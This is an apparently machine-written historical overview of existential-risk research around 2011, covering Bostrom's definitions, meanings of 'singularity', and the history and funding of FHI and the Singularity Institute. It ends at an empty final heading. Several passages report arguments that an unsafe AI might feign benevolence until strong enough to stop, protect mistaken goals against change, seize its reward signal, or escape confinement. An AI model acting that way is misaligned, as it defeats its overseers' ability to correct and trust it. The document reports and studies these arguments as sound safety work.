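# Where existential-risk research was found and discussed around 2011

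## What existential-risk research meant around 2011

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of how people might prevent them. Around 2011, very few people did it under that name. Oxford University had one institute for it, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and California had one nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Much of the public discussion took place on a web forum called LessWrong and on two older email lists, Extropians and SL4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, conceded in FHI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page he first put online in 2011, that existential risks "have barely been studied". But the people in these places shared a vocabulary, most of which was older than LessWrong.

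### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The central definition comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). A risk is existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks into six categories by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it threatens one person, a group or all of humankind. Its intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if they can't. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

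The paper began as a talk Bostrom gave at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. Soon afterward, in a post on the group's website titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered readers a "beefed-up version" of the talk and asked for comments. According to Oxford's record of the article, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale.

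Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser category than existential risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) used the phrase for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A flu pandemic that kills 10 million people counts, even if it spares some region entirely, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 does not. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no need to set an exact threshold between the two. By their standard, history includes many global catastrophes, such as the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars. Existential risks are the most severe subset, and humanity has never experienced an existential catastrophe and could not learn from the first one.

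A plague that killed 90% of the 2011 population would leave about 700 million people, roughly as many as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century. It would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if the survivors' descendants never recovered. If they rebuilt in 300 years, or even in 3,000, humanity would keep most of its potential. Bostrom used the term "crunch" for outcomes in which humanity survives but never recovers. He suggested that one could happen because industrial society may already have used up the coal, oil and ores that a primitive society would need to rebuild. He thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction. Bostrom (2013) added in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that we should expect civilisation to be rebuilt eventually, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail.

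Before a plague strikes, nobody knows which case it is. Bostrom (2002) held that this uncertainty was enough to make something an existential risk. He counted all-out nuclear war because no one could be sure humanity would survive it, and the first atomic test because some physicists had worried at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere. This makes the category's boundary rather vague, since almost any large disaster has some small chance of ending humanity. Philosophers were still working on the definition two decades later. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asked, among other things, whether the definition should depend on how events turn out or on what one could expect beforehand, and judged it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to.

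Why did anyone think the distinction between 90% and everybody so important? Bostrom's 2013 paper, which circulated as a draft in 2011, borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills 100%. Most people see the big difference between the first two. Parfit saw a much bigger one between the last two, because only the last destroys all the later generations. Bostrom put numbers on it. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time, and a life lasts about a century, then 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. (The institute's question page made it ten billion, which looks like a slip by a factor of a hundred.)

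The arithmetic is easy, but it rests on debatable premises: that lives have positive value, that the values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who gives little weight to merely possible people can accept all of Bostrom's definitions and still think the 90% plague is most of the tragedy. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledged that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than an ordinary global one depends "very sensitively" on the weight given to such people.

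The probabilities were even less certain. Researchers could count craters and track orbits to estimate the risk from asteroids, but they had no such record for the malicious use of a future technology, so they relied on analogy and judgement. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that putting the chance of existential disaster below 25% would be "misguided", and called this his subjective opinion. By 2013 he was reporting that 10–20% for the present century was typical among people who had looked into it. Neither figure rests on data as an asteroid estimate does, and the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier one had no time limit.

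### Three meanings of "singularity"

The other word a newcomer met everywhere was "singularity", a supposed turning point brought about by technology, usually by machines smarter than people. People had been using the word in different senses for years. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to limit a discussion on the Extropians email list to the meaning used by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Hanson complained that lots of people saw big, fast change coming, but "few seem to agree on what that is or ...". Vinge then replied himself, with a statement so broad that Hanson gave up. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

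Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, also took part in that argument and later wrote the most useful overview of it. In an essay for the institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The first is accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the past is a poor guide to how much will change in one's own lifetime. In the strong version, the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that can be used to predict roughly when artificial intelligence will arrive.

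The second sense, which was Vinge's original one, is the event horizon. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future becomes fundamentally strange. The strong version of the claim is that the future becomes entirely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

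The third is the intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design even better machines. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the process stops after about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If the average is above 1, it keeps growing until it reaches physical limits.

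Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, predicts what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable and assumes a steady pace that the intelligence-explosion school denies.

Only the intelligence explosion led directly to research on risk. People can use a smooth curve to estimate a date for AI, but not to tell whether the result will be good or bad. If there is a strict event horizon, nobody can answer that question in advance, though Vinge himself listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman machine or bind it with safe rules. An intelligence explosion has a starting point, and what follows depends heavily on the goals of the first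 self-improving machine, which people could work on in advance.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) presents the Singularity Institute's own case. The argument starts from indifference rather than malice. Human survival takes energy and materials, and a very capable machine may have other uses for them, whatever its goal. The machine might also improve faster than people can devise safeguards, because by the time someone writes the crucial software, there may be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. Good behavior at first would prove little, since an unsafe machine might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop. If all of this holds, the safety work has to be done before such a machine is built.

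The step about speed was the most disputed. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that the easiest improvements come first and that diminishing returns could slow the process, but they thought it was more likely to be fast. They didn't claim to know when it would begin. Hanson had pointed out in 1998 that computers had become enormously faster over the century without much increase in the rate of economic growth, while growth had sped up over the previous hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of brains. The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might not yet have been powerful enough to matter, but neither man had the evidence to settle the question.

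Finney also argued, in reply to the event horizon, that some crude predictions about much smarter minds may be possible. Even if we would understand superhuman minds as little as insects understand us, a butterfly predicts that a human, as a large animal, may be dangerous, and it is often right. The institute's claim about energy and materials is about as crude as the butterfly's prediction.

By 2011 the word "singularity" embarrassed even some sympathisers. In the LessWrong thread *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom* (2011), one commenter said he felt ashamed whenever he linked anyone to the Singularity Institute's site, because of the "rapture of the nerds" associations. Another reported that Yudkowsky also regretted the name and had joked that it should have been the Good Institute, after I. J. Good.

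### Friendly AI and transhumanism

The Singularity Institute wanted someone to build what it called Friendly AI, a self-improving AI that reliably keeps goals good for humans. Yudkowsky announced a book-length treatment to the Extropians list on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), and the institute published it as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a shorter introduction from the same spring, describes it in everyday terms as an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity, and contrasts it with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

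The 2010 paper is more exact about the hard part, which is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself. It treats a guarantee about results as too much to ask. Nobody could prove from the program of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but one could inspect the program and see that it searched for winning positions. The hope was for a guarantee of that second kind, about what the AI is trying to do. The paper's reason for optimism is that Gandhi, if offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. Most goal systems should protect themselves in the same way, provided the AI can correctly foresee what a change to itself will do.

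A machine with slightly wrong goals would protect those too, and the right ones are hard to write down. Human values are complicated, people can't see most of the complexity by introspection, and they revise their values over time. An AI given the explicit morals of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. One suggestion was that an AI might learn values by studying people, and another was that it might do what we would ask of it if we knew everything it knew. Both were sketches. In 2011 Friendly AI was a research goal, and no one had a method for reaching it.

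Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, such as ageing. *Philosopher Nick Bostrom on Existential Risks* (2013), a blog profile, describes Bostrom as a proponent, and the view influenced his definitions. His 2002 paper defines a crunch as any outcome in which humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity". His list of possible causes includes the technology proving too difficult. Bostrom's scheme would therefore count a comfortable, stable, technologically modest civilisation lasting a million years as an existential disaster, though a reader with no wish to become posthuman might see nothing wrong with it. The extinction half of the definition doesn't depend on transhumanism, which may be why most discussion stuck to it.

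### How the venues descended from one another

The venues of 2011 grew out of one another, largely through the same few people, so an argument that appeared in several of them often came from the same small group. In the 1990s these people met on the Extropians list, an email list for transhumanists, where Hanson, Finney, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all joined the 1998 argument about the singularity. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, the first message on SL4, a list for discussing superintelligent AI and existential risks, went out on 6 February 2000, and the Singularity Institute followed in July of that year. Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and an early list of its contributors includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Finney. Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with his Overcoming Bias posts.

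Bostrom's website gave that newcomer an imperfect starting point in 2011. In the LessWrong thread about the site, a commenter pointed out that Bostrom's draft paper mentioned "singletons" and "simulators" without explaining either, which made it easier to follow for readers who already knew the subject. Newcomers had to work out where to find the academic papers, how to keep up with the Singularity Institute's work on AI, and how to join discussions on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong that had started years earlier. They also had to find the smaller forums and new institutes, and judge whether the old mailing lists were still worth joining. Eventually they would have a question to ask, a paper to place or money to give, and would have to decide who should get it. Anyone retracing those steps today also has to find what survives and establish when it was written.

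## Reading the academic work: the Future of Humanity Institute

A reader in 2011 could get most of the scholarly work on existential risk for free. Bostrom kept his papers on his own website, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) issued technical reports for pieces that were too short, too technical or too odd for a journal. FHI's *Archived Papers* page has five of these reports from 2008 to 2011. Choosing what to read first was harder, because FHI's few researchers wrote about many subjects.

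### FHI's money, people and interests

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but the details are hazy. A small part of the gift was enough to pay a few people for three years.

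*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account of what followed. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who knew Bostrom's circle from the Extropians list, joined FHI in January 2006. He reports that Martin's new Oxford school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Others, such as Robin Hanson, were unpaid research associates who earned their living elsewhere.

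Private donors supplied most of the rest. Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011) compared FHI with the Singularity Institute, and a commenter, David Althaus, worked out FHI's finances from its annual report. In the academic year 2008–09, about half the budget came from the Martin School and half from donors, who gave £231,000, including £161,308 from a single unnamed philanthropist. If the halves were equal, about 85% of FHI's income came from one school and one donor. For half of the two years to 2010, the staff consisted only of Bostrom and Sandberg, because one colleague was on maternity leave and another had only just arrived.

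Sandberg describes three interests that gradually took shape: human enhancement and other technologies that might change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risk, and how to think well about matters this uncertain. Enhancement dominated at first, largely because of ENHANCE, a project the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and its neighbour, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled the part about improving mental abilities.

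FHI's report for 2008–2010 highlighted 22 journal articles, and Kaj_Sotala found that other works had cited them 59 times. One article on cognitive enhancement accounted for 39 of those citations, though a draft of it had been online since 2006. The next most cited, with five, was a paper on estimating very small risks. Citations take years to build up, so these counts are a poor measure of quality, but they suggest that few academics had yet taken up the work on risk.

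### What to read, in order

The place to start was the 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined existential risk. Besides the crunch, it describes three ways for things to go permanently wrong. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation arises but gradually loses the things people value.

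Bostrom ranked the possible bangs by rough likelihood, as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, because a self-replicating machine that eats the biosphere looked easier to build than a defence against one. Nuclear war came second. The chance that we live in a computer simulation and that someone will turn it off came third, though he admitted this might seem frivolous to some readers. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and an engineered virus fifth. He cited a recent case in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open literature.

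The paper also gives an economic reason why such risks may be neglected. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so markets may supply too little of it.

The 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* came next, with chapters on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, nanotechnology and much else. In 2006, Yudkowsky had put free drafts of his two chapters on the Singularity Institute's website and asked readers to report any gross mistakes. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* and copied it to four mailing lists, so people on those lists could read and criticise part of the book before Oxford University Press published it.

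In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, which Sandberg counts as a milestone in building an academic community. Hanson spoke on social collapse, the sociologist James Hughes on the biases of people who expect the end of the world, and Peter Taylor on insurance. The programme also listed physicists, a terrorism researcher and the president of the Ploughshares Fund, which works against nuclear weapons. For a newcomer, this was probably the best evidence that the subject extended beyond transhumanists and AI.

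At that year's meetings, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked participants to estimate various risks. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%, a much-quoted figure. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk* site fairly calls the survey an "informal expert poll". The participants had chosen to spend several days in Oxford discussing catastrophe, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so the 19% is best read as a report of what that group believed.

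### Two papers on method

The two papers from 2010 are the most distinctive items on the list. They are about how to reason when the evidence is poor, and anyone who can do a little arithmetic can follow their central arguments.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg wrote *Probing the Improbable* for the *Journal of Risk Research*. Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. That is the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. But scientists do make mistakes, in theory, in modelling and in plain calculation. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

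P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

As a made-up example, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the second term is one in a million. The physicists' own figure adds only one in a billion, so the total risk is about a thousand times what they reported. Making the original calculation more precise won't help, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that it is wrong.

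The weak point is P(X | not A), because nobody can look up the right number. If the physicists' safety argument is wrong, the accelerator may still be safe for some other reason. So the paper's argument doesn't show that accelerators are dangerous. According to Sandberg, the paper found only that earlier safety analyses were "somewhat flawed" and that future ones could be more watertight. One natural remedy is to have several independent arguments for safety, since they are unlikely to all fail.

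*Anthropic Shadow*, by Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom, appeared in *Risk Analysis* and deals with the historical record. It starts from the fact that people can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist. For example, a type of catastrophe might strike half of a thousand planets like ours and wipe out the ancestors of any future observers on nine in ten of the planets it hits. Observers would then appear on the 500 planets it missed and on 50 of those it hit. If they all checked their geological records, 50 out of 550 would find a trace of the catastrophe. The observers would conclude that it strikes about one planet in eleven, when it actually strikes one in two.

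If a catastrophe has probability P and kills off the observers' line with probability Q, survivors will find it in their past with probability P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ). If Q is zero, this equals P and the record is unbiased. As Q approaches one, it falls towards zero however large P is. So the bias hardly matters for earthquakes or ordinary epidemics, and it is worst for the events that extinction researchers care about most. It slightly affects even asteroid estimates, for which the data are unusually good. Craters on the Moon provide a partial check, since an impact there wouldn't have stopped observers from evolving on Earth.

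Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had already applied the same idea in a short piece for *Nature* in 2005. They used it to put an upper limit on the risk from a category of unknown catastrophes, so the reasoning can reassure as well as alarm. Still, both of the 2010 papers mostly give reasons to distrust low estimates of risk. Neither estimates how likely an engineered plague or a hostile AI is, since there was no existing calculation or historical record of those risks to correct.

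### existential-risk.org and the working paper

In December 2011 Bostrom opened a website that put much of this in one place. The site was first at a .com address, which a LessWrong reader thought made it look slightly cranky. He asked for comments, "nitpicky or not", in *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom*, and soon moved the site to .org and redesigned it.

The version of the site that survives from 2013 has a reading list with a line or two on why each item matters. The Future of Humanity Institute included opposing views, such as a paper by the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct so long as it isn't very soon. The institute also pointed out that people often misquoted the astronomer Martin Rees as giving a fifty-fifty chance of extinction, when he had given our present civilisation a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Some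 entries date from 2012 and 2013, so the first visitors saw a shorter list, though one of them already praised the site's summaries of academic papers.

The main new item on the site was a working paper by Bostrom, then under review at a journal. He first called it *The Concept of Existential Risk*, then *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*. *Global Policy* published it in February 2013 under the milder title *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Anyone who followed the site could read the argument more than a year before then.

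Besides refining the definition, Bostrom used the paper to defend a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to do the most good. They can't calculate the effects of their actions over millions of years, but they may be able to tell whether an action makes permanent disaster more or less likely. The rule is much less helpful when an action lowers one existential risk and raises another, as faster progress in some technology easily might.

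### Journals that took this work

No journal specialised in existential risk, so papers appeared wherever an editor was willing to take them. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published Bostrom's 2002 paper, had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and was friendly to the subject, but it had little influence outside transhumanist circles. Mainstream journals also published some of this work. *Risk Analysis* published Jason Matheny's 2007 review, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, which argued in part that prevention was cost-effective, and later published *Anthropic Shadow*. The ethics journal *Utilitas* had published Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* in 2003. These mainstream papers discussed risk, probability or value in terms familiar to each journal's usual readers.

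Papers on AI were harder to place, and in 2011 researchers relied heavily on special journal issues and edited volumes. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was preparing an issue of responses to an article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers, and an edited volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, was taking chapters. In the comments on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), a LessWrong post, one of Sandberg's co-authors said that their paper on brain emulation and AI was going to the Chalmers issue and at least two other pieces to the edited volume. The same commenter said that a paper on containing a superintelligence had been accepted for a conference that was then cancelled, so it needed another venue.

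The post itself argued that these were the wrong places. Few AI researchers took safety seriously, and they read journals of computer science and machine learning, whose editors had little interest in philosophy or futurism. The writer, who had been at a workshop on rationality the week before, tried to estimate what it would be worth to get in. Assume a 10% risk from AI, and assume that a hundred good papers at $100,000 each would win over 30% of researchers. Then $10 million buys a three-point cut in the risk. With seven billion people alive, that is 21 lives per dollar. (The post has "a little over two", which is a slip by a factor of ten.)

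Yudkowsky thought the model was fundamentally wrong. He argued that worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher how to build a safe machine, and that if one researcher gives up, the next carries on, so persuasion only gains a little time. Another commenter answered that universities had far more clever people than the Singularity Institute would ever employ, and that some of them, once convinced, would work on the problem themselves. This seems the better argument for academic papers, but it depends on there being problems that an academic could make progress on. One sceptic couldn't imagine a hundred papers all warning that AI was dangerous. The reply was that most should address narrower questions, such as whether a particular kind of goal system stays stable.

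### The Winter Intelligence Conference and the turn to AI

By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement because, as Sandberg tells it, the field's likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

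FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, took place in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011, and only part of it was about danger. According to FHI's programme, Friday was a symposium on a book about the unity of consciousness, and Saturday covered unusual forms of intelligence, including that of groups. Sunday was about the future of machines. Bostrom spoke on controlling a superintelligence, Demis Hassabis later described how neuroscience and machine learning might together produce a general AI, and Yudkowsky closed the day with a talk called "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple". The programme lists Hassabis under University College London, but he had just founded DeepMind.

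On the Monday a smaller group met in the boardroom of the Ashmolean Museum to discuss Bostrom's manuscript. Registration filled up, and everyone had to read about 125 pages beforehand. The four sessions covered the lead-up to an intelligence explosion, the powers a superintelligence might have, the dynamics of the change, and what would happen by default.

The Future of Humanity Institute put fourteen of the fifteen talks from the first three days online as videos and later added a written report and a survey on machine intelligence, so people who weren't there could still follow most of the event. The Monday discussion has no video. The manuscript, then the most detailed treatment of AI risk, does not seem to have been meant for anyone but the participants, so it reached a few dozen people at most, and everyone else had to wait three years for the book.

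FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Sandberg records a further £1.2 million from the Martin School for 2012–2014 to study the long-range effects of technology. A second Winter Intelligence Conference ran alongside that year's main conference on artificial general intelligence in December 2012, so people trying to build such machines were in the same building as those worried about them.

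### Why the output was so scattered

Some readers on LessWrong thought FHI did too much work unrelated to existential risk. In the thread under Kaj_Sotala's comparison, Althaus pointed out that Eric Mandelbaum, recently a paid researcher at FHI, had written on John Locke's answer to a seventeenth-century puzzle about sight and touch. Althaus added that Milan Cirkovic, an associate, seemed to work mainly on theoretical physics. If these readers were right, a count of FHI's papers and citations overstated its work on extinction.

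Bostrom had already answered this in the thread about safety culture. He agreed that the work was dispersed and blamed "the lack of unrestricted funds". Without enough money from private donors, FHI had to apply for academic grants, which obliged it to study other things. He added that it would be a pity if donors took the less relevant work as a reason not to give. When asked how much of an extra unrestricted donation would go to research that someone with the Singularity Institute's outlook would value, he said "a high fraction".

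This answer was convenient for a man who needed donations, but a good deal of evidence supports it. ENHANCE was exactly the kind of grant he described, and Sandberg, writing after the institute had closed and he no longer had money to raise, also remembered taking on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Money wasn't the only reason, since Sandberg adds that outside faculty sat on the appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work other academics would understand. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, estimated that a two-year post cost about $200,000 and that one in every two or three hires turned out as useful as Sandberg or Ord. By that estimate, a donor would have paid $400,000 to $600,000 for each researcher of the kind the critics wanted.

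Althaus noticed that FHI had a budget of £263,113 in 2006–07 but spent only £135,815, which looked odd for an institute short of money. He wondered if he was misreading the tables, and nobody in the thread settled the question.

Outsiders could read FHI's papers, watch its talks and sometimes attend its events, but its website had no forum where they could post. Many students and scholars asked to visit, but FHI had room for only a few. FHI had also lent its name to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where outsiders could respond. When Bostrom wanted reactions to his new website and draft paper, he read them in a LessWrong thread and replied there.

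## Following the AI work: the Singularity Institute

People who wanted to follow the work on AI, or take part in it, had to look to the Singularity Institute in California, which was far more open to outsiders than FHI. It ran a public conference, took on volunteers and unpaid researchers, and during 2011 promoted one man from visiting fellow to executive director. Most of the criticism from the period concerns how hard it was to tell what all this achieved.

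### Aims and open problems

Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, but it had no strategic plan until August 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, then an intern, spent over a hundred hours writing one with the rest of the staff. The *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the institute's mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". The staff planned to do this by solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, bringing in people and money, and running the organisation better.

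The institute planned to state the open research problems clearly, then look at universities and events like the Math Olympiad for people to solve them. If yearly donations rose by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for olympiad-level students. The administrative plans suggest that the institute had been run informally. Staff would have job descriptions and keep work logs, an independent accountant would audit the books, and a line of credit would cover the payroll when cash ran short.

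One of the open problems comes from the argument about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, Yudkowsky said he couldn't turn this argument into a proof about machines. An AI about to rewrite itself needs some assurance that it can trust its successor's reasoning. The obvious way to get one is to prove, for every statement P, that if the successor can prove P, then P is true. But a consistent AI can't prove this about a successor that reasons in the same formal system, if that system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can already prove P. An AI that had the assurance for every P could therefore prove every P, including 0 = 1. Yudkowsky didn't know how to build a self-modifying AI that wouldn't notice this and conclude that it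 should delete its own proof system.

Muehlhauser listed more unsolved problems. For example, an AI's goals refer to things in its model of the world, and nobody knew how to keep the goals the same when the model changed. Also, nobody knew how to make an AI care about the world rather than its reward signal, which a clever enough machine might seize.

### The institute in 2011, and the ways in

The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has put that name into many of its old web pages. One of them, *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011), describes the institute's activities that year. More than 900 people attended the Singularity Summit in New York, and a smaller Summit took place in Salt Lake City. The institute also held a one-week "minicamp" and a ten-week "boot camp" in rationality, and it recruited seven research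 associates. Its researchers wrote three chapters for the *Singularity Hypotheses* volume and four other papers.

The institute did all this with very little money. In December 2011 it had about $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000 for seven staff, or $50,000 each. Because there were other costs too, the staff thought they had almost enough for one more year without hiring any researchers. The Summit had brought in over $300,000 of the year's income. About a third came from ticket sales and a third from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

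The Summit was the easiest place to start, since anyone could buy a ticket. The 2011 speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel, the physicist Max Tegmark and the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings. Few of them worked on AI risk, and a LessWrong user asked Muehlhauser whether the event should focus more on the institute's own interests. The argument for keeping it broad was that it made money and occasionally led a speaker to do relevant work. The plan names the philosopher David Chalmers, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who did so. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a written exchange about whether the institute deserved support, Tallinn also valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread its ideas.

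A more committed person could apply to be a visiting fellow, which meant moving to the San Francisco Bay Area and working unpaid. Muehlhauser had assumed he wasn't special enough, until Louie Helm, a volunteer who later became the institute's director of development, talked him into it over Skype. He moved in April 2011 and joined the staff on 1 September. In November he became executive director, because the president, Michael Vassar, was leaving to start a medical company. His quick rise shows how few people the institute had to choose from. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told his story to encourage applicants, and asked them to let the institute "be the ones who say 'No.'" Another user had worried about how it looked to be run by a recent intern. Muehlhauser wasn't concerned, and said the institute cared about competence and commitment rather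 than length of service.

The research associates were unpaid too, but they could live anywhere and work with the staff over the internet. The institute wanted another four to eight, mainly in AI and decision theory. People who only wanted to read could find a handful of long documents, written over a decade, on the publications page. Besides *Creating Friendly AI*, the plan highlights *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky's version of the idea that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more. It also lists *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), on how an agent should choose when others can predict its reasoning.

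Supporters had trouble finding out what the staff did. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), the first of a monthly series, opens with a supporter's complaint of being "in the dark". It shows that much of the month went to work other than research. Muehlhauser and a colleague continued an overview paper, and Carl Shulman worked on two more with FHI's researchers. The staff also booked speakers, designed a website, built a donor database, tested rationality lessons and wrote thank-you notes to hundreds of people. Google had just raised its donation of advertising to $40,000 a month, more than the institute paid its entire staff.

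### Why an institute about AI taught reasoning

Yudkowsky described the rationality work to Baez as a detour. After several years of "beating my head against the wall" trying to get other people involved in AI, he decided he had to go back and explain the basics first. He said AI research couldn't compete for support with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience understood a few ideas about judgement, which might help them see why the more appealing cause was the wrong one. These ideas were scope insensitivity (people's tendency to care about as much for two thousand victims as for two hundred thousand), the affect heuristic (judging an option by how it makes you feel), and marginal expected utility (the extra good that one more dollar or hour can be expected to do).

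He reported that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. He planned to finish a book on rationality, spend at least a year studying mathematics, and then return permanently to the decision theory of self-modifying machines.

Another of Muehlhauser's reasons was that nobody can run a dozen intelligence explosions and see what happens, so researchers have to get the answer right by argument rather than experiment. He also had some evidence that the detour brought in money. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote to teach the same ideas, had brought in perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the 2011 summer appeal. According to Anissimov's *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*, that appeal raised $250,000, so the story may have brought in $50,000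 to $60,000, or about one person's pay.

The institute had money and readers, but one LessWrong commenter pointed out that years of blogging on rationality, much of it meant to recruit, had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Someone replied that many talented mathematicians and programmers had shown interest, and that some were now in doctoral programmes, but that there wasn't yet a research team for them to join. In the thread under Muehlhauser's video, a reader complained that the institute kept finding excuses not to publish statistics on whether the camps had worked. Muehlhauser's argument shows why good reasoning matters when experiments are impossible, but it gives no reason to think that a ten-week course produces good reasoning.

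The staff already planned to hand the rationality training to a new organisation, and most readers in the thread *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) approved. One argued that people who gave to the institute expected their money to go to AI. The same reader said that many sceptics and atheists regarded the singularity as a fringe belief, so the connection could only harm the teaching of rationality. Another thought the training might one day support itself in every major city, and would then take up the institute's attention if the institute kept it. A third asked why the Summit wasn't moving too. Muehlhauser said it might at some point, but the training came first.

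### The question of rigour

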